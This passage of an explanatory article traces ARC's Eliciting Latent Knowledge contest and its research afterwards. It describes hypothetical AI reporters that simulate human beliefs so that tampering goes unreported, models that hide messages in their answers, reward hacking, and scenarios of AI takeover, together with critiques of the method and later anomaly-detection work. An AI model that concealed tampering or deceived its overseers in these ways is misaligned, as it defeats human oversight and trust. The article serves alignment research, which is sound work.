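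Better entries closed these channels by removing variations in wording or using questions with only a few possible answers, and by requiring the reporter's answers to be consistent with each other. The reporter could then no longer make up each uncertain answer separately. It could send a message only through its choice of an entire possible world that a human would find believable, and encoding a message that way might take far too much computation.

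ARC's harder counterexample assumes that the reporter can do this efficiently. Some facts, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, have almost no bearing on anything else people ask about, so the reporter can give any answer to questions about them. The builder can exclude obviously irrelevant questions. But whenever people think tampering is possible, the observations also leave much more relevant facts undetermined, including whether tampering has occurred. The reporter would use its answer to that question as part of the code too.

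ARC counted this as a substantial further assumption about the world and awarded prizes to the entries that required it. Whether an entry received $1,000 or at least $5,000 therefore depended on how much the breaker had to assume. Both versions of the strategy lost the game. The winners in this family included Maxwell and Kumar, whose earlier proposals ARC had also rewarded.

### Requiring continuous answers

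Sam Marks was the only prizewinner listed for another strategy, which penalizes a reporter for abrupt changes in its answers. In ARC's example, a robber steals the diamond while putting up a screen that shows a film of the untouched room. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and the time halves with each attempt after that. On the tenth attempt it takes 1/512 of a second, and ARC supposes that this is the first time it goes up entirely between two camera frames.

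The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, and the direct translator gives almost the same answers about both. The human simulator reports a theft on each of the first nine attempts, because a person would see the screen go up. On the tenth it reports that the diamond is safe, because a person watching that video would no longer infer a theft.

To use this difference, the developers need a measure of how much the world has changed. The most direct measure is the distance between the predictor's internal states. They could look for pairs of states $z$ and $z'$ that are very close together and penalize the reporter when its answers $R(z)$ and $R(z')$ are far apart. They could also limit the test to questions whose answers should change smoothly, such as where an object is and which way it faces.

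The counterexample is a predictor whose internal state doesn't change smoothly with the world. It might describe the world in sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a small change to the sentence but can greatly change what it describes. The direct translator's answers then jump between neighboring states, and the human simulator may come closer to being continuous, in which case the penalty favors the wrong reporter.

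This argument relies on ARC's earlier statement that Bayes nets are only one of its test cases. The announcement says that ARC also considers others, including a predictor that reasons from premises generated by a neural network. A builder who had checked a strategy only against Bayes nets could still lose to a counterexample that used such a predictor.

The builder might require the predictor to learn a smoother representation, such as one in which the observations or the passage of time are continuous functions of its state. ARC wasn't sure that such a representation always exists. Even if it does, the properties used to enforce smoothness can themselves change abruptly. For example, a continuous change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change its position a few seconds later. ARC had found no definition of continuity that avoided these problems, or that at least made the direct translator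 more continuous than the human simulator.

Marks had received the largest award in the first round. The Alignment Research Center reported in *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that 30 of the proposals arrived before 14 January and earned $70,000 in prizes, including $20,000 for Marks. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he was on ARC's board.

### How consistently ARC applied the standard

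Requiring a "new" counterexample means deciding when two counterexamples are the same. This problem came up with entries that penalized a reporter for reading too many of the predictor's activations. The ELK report had already discussed a similar penalty and given a counterexample, in which it takes fewer activations to determine what a person will believe than what is true. Some entrants instead penalized the reporter if another model could reconstruct the observations from the activations it had read. The counterexample to this version had an identical structure but wasn't technically the same, and ARC found it ambiguous whether such entries deserved a prize. ARC seldom had to decide, because most of these entries had other components that required a more complex counterexample.

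The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that it had made many fuzzy judgment calls, had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and had no doubt made plenty of mistakes that it didn't have time to correct. It warned that some interesting ideas had not met the prize condition, so the lack of a prize was not a reliable sign of a proposal's value.

ARC also underestimated how similar the entries would be. At the start of the contest, it had described a large space of possible strategies and said it had explored only a small fraction of them. Afterwards it reported that most entries took approaches it had also considered, although several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. The space of good ideas may be smaller than ARC had thought, but the entrants had all started from the same problem and worked examples, which would push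 them toward similar ideas in any case.

### The contest as training and as a test

ARC wanted new ideas from the contest, but it also described the contest as a way to support people while they learned the problem well enough to contribute, and as an introduction to its way of thinking. Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, wrote that the contest existed mostly to find potential hires for ARC, which then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu.

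Karnofsky thought the game made alignment theory unusually approachable. A newcomer could attempt one move and one countermove without solving an open problem, and could ask naive questions along the way. He also liked the quick feedback that the worst-case standard gives, since researchers in a young theoretical field can easily spend years on insights that turn out not to matter. But he expected most people who tried the game to spend more than half their time working out the rules.

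Several people reported in the comments how long their work had taken. Rohin Shah spent about five hours becoming very familiar with the ELK report, then one hour producing the hypothetical-sensor proposal and its counterexample. Christiano had to clarify the result considerably, and Shah hadn't checked whether it would have survived all the counterexamples known at the time. Karnofsky had spent 10 to 15 hours by early January and didn't feel clearly on track for a prize. After another 10 to 15 hours, he had the proposals that would have won $15,000.

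Ajeya Cotra, who coauthored the ELK report, had spent about 100 hours writing it and had the seed of an idea after less than half an hour of trying. Cotra estimated that someone starting with the finished report would have needed about 10 hours to reach that point and another 10 to turn the idea into an algorithm with a counterexample. Those 20 hours would have given roughly a 50% chance of winning $5,000, or an expected 40 hours per prize.

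These figures are little evidence of how long an outsider would need, because Shah had an extensive background in alignment and both Karnofsky and Cotra had often discussed the subject with Christiano. Ben West, a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism who had never done technical safety research, took a week off to try. West found a strategy that handled the report's counterexamples to various penalties but failed on a very similar one, and thought most of the learning had happened in the first three days.

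Xu suggested that someone with a technical degree but no background in alignment would look like a fairly good fit for the field if they produced a decent proposal after about 30 hours, split equally between reading, resolving confusions and trying out ideas. For someone who had already thought a lot about alignment, Xu's figure was two to eight hours. Xu added that a person who takes longer might still be a good researcher.

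Doing well at the game also didn't necessarily mean making progress on ELK. West didn't think the week had brought humanity noticeably closer to solving alignment. Karnofsky's proposals met ARC's standard for prize money three times, but he wasn't excited about any of them as a substantive advance. He had, however, come to understand the ELK report well enough to nitpick it.

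## Objections to the method, the replies, and ARC's later work

### The odds of success

The contest ended without a solution to ELK. Many people thought Christiano had set himself an impossible task, because they were sure that any algorithm would produce a deceptive AI under some conditions. In *My research methodology*, he guessed that there was a 25 to 50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story. He called feasibility one of his biggest concerns. His optimism was based mostly on intuitions, and he thought it would be crazy to be confident because of them.

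One reason came from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where researchers surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. Christiano thought alignment was messy in practice but that its worst-case version was more like a theory problem. He also noted that modern machine learning relies on simple algorithms that look good in theory and keep working at larger scales, so an alignment method might do the same. He admitted that theorists usually start with a far more precisely stated problem.

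The most disputed intuition was that competent designers should be able to rule out an AI plotting against its makers, because it is such a strange failure. One commenter objected that strong optimization for almost any goal leads to this failure by default, and that nobody could yet describe in detail a system that avoids it. Christiano compared the failure to opening a compressed file and finding that your computer now sends your keystrokes to a stranger. He argued that insecure software is also the default, but programmers should be able to prevent this whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. By contrast, he saw no reason to think anyone could build a bridge that stays up even in the worst case.

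Christiano also saw value in a failed search. He expected that it would probably turn up simple situations in which misalignment seems inevitable, along with some explanation of why, and he called this a great "consolation prize". Friedl's theorem is a small example, because a builder who accepts it knows to look for information beyond behavior.

Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that theory would produce no big insights and only empirical work would matter. He therefore wanted people to do both kinds of work at once.

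### When a failure story is plausible

Rohin Shah supported the method but asked how Christiano could tell when a failure story was compelling enough to go back to looking for algorithms. Shah's example was iterated amplification, Christiano's earlier proposal for training an AI with the help of many copies of itself. Around 2016, people had pointed out that it might struggle to translate between two languages if each person involved knew only one. Shah thought Christiano's later case against the approach was mostly a clearer and more general version of this objection.

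Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, so his bar for plausibility is low. He doubted that iterated amplification had ever been free of failure stories, but until mid-2017 he had thought that something like it could work without too many big changes. He attributed the delay partly to moving into applied work and partly to not understanding what a safe system would need to do. He added that there is no clear line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm. Researchers can use his low bar to decide when an algorithm has failed in the worst case, but this history suggests that they need another way to decide when to give up on it.

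Another commenter pointed out that the method is fast only at rejecting algorithms, since that takes a single failure story. Accepting an algorithm means ruling out every plausible failure story, which may require the understanding of neural networks that the method was supposed to do without. At best, Christiano hoped for convincing arguments and some years in which people tried and failed to find a failure story, rather than a proof of safety. Even then, experiments could reveal something everyone had missed.

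Christiano defended the vagueness of "plausible" by comparing it to early cryptography. Cryptographers began by telling stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. They gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security, which roughly means that an eavesdropper can't efficiently learn anything about a message from its encrypted form. Christiano hoped that alignment research was gradually working towards a precise problem in the same way.

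Wei Dai asked why the comparison didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic, given that systems with security proofs have turned out to be insecure. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe attacks that a proof doesn't cover, and that the attacks succeed mainly because people don't give security enough priority. He conceded that he might become more pessimistic if he studied cases where the analysis had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. His reply defends theorists' ability to anticipate failures, but that ability wouldn't protect an AI developer who ignored their warnings.

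### Speculative dangers and testable questions

Alex Turner complained that the game encourages researchers to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring a tiny, contorted part of the solution space. They may then discard an approach that experiments would have supported.

Turner described a network that first learns by prediction and imitation, and then receives rewards for approaching a diamond but not other objects. A breaker will suggest that the network might come to value the reward signal instead of diamonds. Turner conjectured that the network wouldn't start with a detailed model of its own training. If the first updates attached its motivation to the concept of a diamond, they might leave too little learning signal for the network to develop a motivation based on the training process. Turner wasn't sure of this, but thought researchers could study it by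 finding the concepts that drive the network's decisions and watching how the rewards change them. In Turner's experience, players tended to conclude that basic reinforcement learning won't work instead of asking which training settings produce the failure.

The exchange took place under Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, which treats the game as cooperative. Both players want a safe plan, and each takes responsibility for a different kind of error. Demski argued that the builder may answer a counterexample with evidence or a probability. Suppose a plan fails only if every coin in a set lands tails. With ten coins, the chance of failure is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high when failure is catastrophic. With billions of coins, the builder can safely ignore the chance of failure. If the breaker exposes a testable assumption, the builder may test it next.

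Turner accepted that the criticism applied to the game as Turner had seen people play it, not to the ideal version. Demski granted that players might give counterexamples too much weight and forget to return to ideas they had set aside. Demski also admitted a bias against empirical answers, because it is hard to know whether an observation about today's networks will hold for much more capable ones.

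Demski and Turner still disagreed about large networks. Demski suspected that a big enough network already contains parts that model the training process, and that training therefore has to select against them. Turner replied that this argument would count against every possible loss function, even a perfect one.

Demski's defense doesn't fully cover ARC's version of the game, in which a builder can't dismiss a counterexample because it is unlikely. ARC acknowledges that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models. Christiano doubted that this was much of a loss, because he knew of no alignment scheme that needed models to be complicated. A messier model is more likely to have some part that people can understand, but less likely to consist entirely of such parts.

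### Choosing a strategy in practice

A researcher who accepts the worst-case standard may still need to know what to try if nothing meets it. The ELK report suggested combining several penalties that each favor the direct translator in some possible worlds. A reader who had commented on an early draft asked why the combination should help in a world with an ontology mismatch, where several of the penalties might favor the human simulator instead.

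Christiano granted that ARC's method was poorly suited to most questions of this kind, and that he would prefer messier reasoning based on experiments once he gave up on the worst case. He thought the reader's worry was plausible for penalties on complexity, less so for penalties on computation time, and not very plausible for the most promising penalties. His main practical hope was to train many different reporters and see whether any reported tampering. Training a reporter might take little compute compared with training the predictor, so developers could train many. The approach would work only if they didn't select reporters for giving alarming answers.

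Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a similar hope in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They combined several predictors trained without labels, hoping that at least one would track the truth. They also trained predictors on easy questions and tested them on harder ones, which is ARC's baseline strategy in another setting.

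In one experiment, the model had to identify which of two solutions to a math problem was correct. The researchers picked one solution at random and either stated in the prompt that a character agreed with it or changed its punctuation or tense. The character's opinion, the most noticeable of these three features, did the most damage. In another experiment, political statements varied independently in truth and political leaning, and most methods detected the leaning even when the prompt asked about truth. The team also tried training sets in which 99% or all of the computer commands were safe, as they might be when a developer is looking for rare attacks. No technique did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining predictors helped only partly.

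A predictor that follows a character's opinion is a simple analogue of the human simulator. The experiments didn't test ARC's central case, in which a model has information about tampering that no person could detect. But they do show that training on easy questions can produce the wrong generalization in ordinary models, which ARC had only argued was possible.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows how inaccurate human labels can be. On a task at which pretrained models are far better than people, five annotators labeled the examples with perfect consistency, but only 60% of their test labels were correct. Training on such labels would reward a reporter for repeating human mistakes on about two questions in five, a problem ARC had set aside by assuming perfect labels. The paper's method avoids human labels by searching for a set of answers that are consistent and that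 the model can predict from one another. It did no better than guessing when the researchers defined "better" poems as those that mentioned the sun, because the model had no information about that definition.

Researchers still use ARC's two reporters to describe the ELK problem. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal one. ARC's counterexample to hypothetical sensors seems to apply here too, because the training data includes only evaluators that existed and so can't determine how the model will answer for one that doesn't exist.

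### Soares and the hard part of alignment

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also works on alignment theory, argued that ELK misses the hard part of the problem. He expected an AI's abilities to begin generalizing far beyond its training at some point, perhaps through a process other than gradient descent, much as human technology grew through culture rather than genes. A reporter that had worked until then could fail just as the AI became dangerous, because the reporter would not understand the AI's new concepts.

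Christiano replied that the argument was too vague to guide research. ARC writes down specific ways in which abilities might generalize, such as an accurate causal model of the world, longer chains of valid deduction, or continued learning by trial and error. It then asks whether a proposed strategy would generalize along with them. He listed four processes besides gradient descent that might challenge ARC's plans:

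- the AI searches internally for hypotheses or policies that work;
- patterns of thought inside the AI compete, and those that gain influence spread;
- the AI reasons about how to think better;
- the AI deploys new algorithms that bring alignment problems of their own.

He thought some of these were real problems but that none ruled out ARC's approach. For example, an aligned AI that invented a new way of thinking would itself want to check that it was safe. ARC also planned to update the reporter after each step of training, so the reporter wouldn't have to interpret a fully trained model with an alien way of thinking from scratch.

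Another commenter objected that the method assumes researchers can state the problem concretely, which may be the hardest part, and that working only on failures people can describe would leave out the unknown ones. Christiano answered that "concrete" doesn't have to mean formal, and that studying particular failures is the usual way to find a deeper pattern. A cryptographer who works on interception attacks isn't neglecting security just because other attacks exist. He agreed that ARC's method would have a problem if there were a good argument that plans will fail in ways nobody can turn into a story, but he hadn't seen such an argument.

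They disagree partly about who has to supply the details. A breaker who can't describe a failure loses the round, even if the suspicion behind it is justified. Christiano's expectations hadn't changed much by 2026, when he wrote in *Returning to ARC* that nothing conceptually surprising has to happen for models to go from hacking into a company for reward to trying to take over a government.

### From reporters to explanations

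Christiano and colleagues had hoped to make significant progress on ELK by the end of 2022. By that November, ARC had moved from training reporters to a different approach, which Christiano described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The approach starts with many cases in which nobody has tampered with anything and the model correctly predicts that the cameras will show the diamond. An algorithm finds an explanation for these predictions, which should depend on the diamond staying in the vault. When the model predicts the same picture for a new plan, the algorithm checks whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction. If it doesn't, the developers treat the plan as suspicious.

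This approach requires a definition of "explanation", but it doesn't require people to label difficult scenes. ARC wanted explanations that were less strict than proofs and that a computer could find and use automatically. Mathematicians already use such arguments informally. For example, if you treat whether $n$ is prime and whether $n+2$ is prime as roughly independent, you should expect infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2.

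*A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, published in 2024, still calls ARC's approach a "builder-breaker" methodology. ARC still made worst-case assumptions and used experiments mainly to generate and probe theoretical ideas, but it had stopped pursuing most of the strategies in the ELK report.

ARC had also found a second use for explanations, estimating the probability of rare and dangerous outputs. In its experiments with small language models, a method inspired by this idea beat simple random sampling but did not beat methods that search for inputs that trigger the rare output.

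In the comments on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, one critic objected that ARC had based its whole plan on formal explanations without results showing they could support it. An ARC researcher defended the search for a mathematical account, partly because other attempts to interpret networks had seldom beaten simple methods at practical tasks, but conceded that ARC had focused too much on specific formal requirements. The critic answered that even very mathematical sciences usually begin with observations and find assumptions that remain true when a system changes a little, and that they seldom advance by revising an ambitious theory after each counterexample. This resembles Turner's objection, but adds that a safe theory can make some assumptions.

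### Obstacles and a narrower bet

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very skeptical of its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi reported that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plans a 10 to 20% chance of success, but thought the real chance was much lower.

The main worry was about facts that have no explanation inside a network. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so an explanation of the model has to include this as a brute fact. But if the explanation can also include as a brute fact that the model behaves well when asked to, it can't be used to tell whether the model is only pretending. Matolcsi saw no way to decide which facts could be left unexplained. Jacob Hilton of ARC eventually agreed that no realistic application could avoid this question.

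Anomaly detection could also flag harmless actions. If an AI protects the diamond with a technology that never appeared in the training cases, the explanation for what the cameras show changes even though the diamond is safe. ARC proposed removing some of the AI's actions and checking what the cameras would then show. Half-finished tampering might leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal, while half-finished protection would at worst lose the diamond.

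This revives the hope that covert tampering has a related form that can be detected, and the December post already contains a counterexample to the simplest version of that idea. If an AI has committed to a hash of its actions, it stops when anyone removes one, so the cameras never disagree. Matolcsi described the opposite error, in which an honest AI appears to have tampered. If a robber is attacking the cameras and the AI is defending them all, removing half of the AI's actions leaves some cameras undefended, and the AI is wrongly suspected. ARC had no answer to this case.

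ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) announced a more concrete goal, which is to predict a network's outputs better than random sampling can. The aim is to analyze how the network works without assuming that its unseen behavior resembles what people have seen. A researcher at ARC illustrated this in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) with a problem about whole numbers. Let $\lambda(i)$ be $+1$ if $i$ has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number, and estimate its average over the first $N = 2^{30}$ numbers after checking a set $C$ of $m$ of them:

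$$\text{sampling: } \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in C}\lambda(i) \qquad\qquad \text{mechanistic: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in C}\lambda(i)$$

If 520 of 1,000 checked numbers give $+1$, sampling gives an estimated average of 0.04. The mechanistic estimate is about 0.00000004, because it assumes the unchecked numbers cancel out unless someone finds a reason they shouldn't. The same caution applies to ELK, because two reporters can agree on every training example and differ on the cases that matter.

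ARC now has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of network more efficiently than sampling, at least when the network's weights are random. Trained networks are harder because their weights contain structure. The researcher wrote that ARC didn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. ARC had mostly set anomaly detection aside for the time being, and the researcher doubted that anyone there could explain in detail how it would work.

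Worst-case reasoning still influences these plans. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's workings could be hidden in this way, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless, so ARC intends to follow the network's structure as training creates it.

Christiano returned as ARC's executive director in 2026. He told Matolcsi that the new plans were bolder and easier to falsify. ARC now expects to explain everything that happens inside a computation and to take only facts about the outside data as given. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. His 2021 estimate of 25 to 50% isn't directly comparable, because it was for finding any strategy that survived the game, with no deadline.

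He also thought that if ARC failed, there was a significant chance it would know within 6 to 12 months. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, he said that ARC couldn't yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that it was prepared to abandon any method that didn't scale as well as training does. He had also moved closer to the view of critics who wanted more contact with real systems. He thought he had underrated scientific understanding in 2016, and that it should now make up the large majority of alignment work, with a smaller effort on fundamentally new methods such as ARC's.
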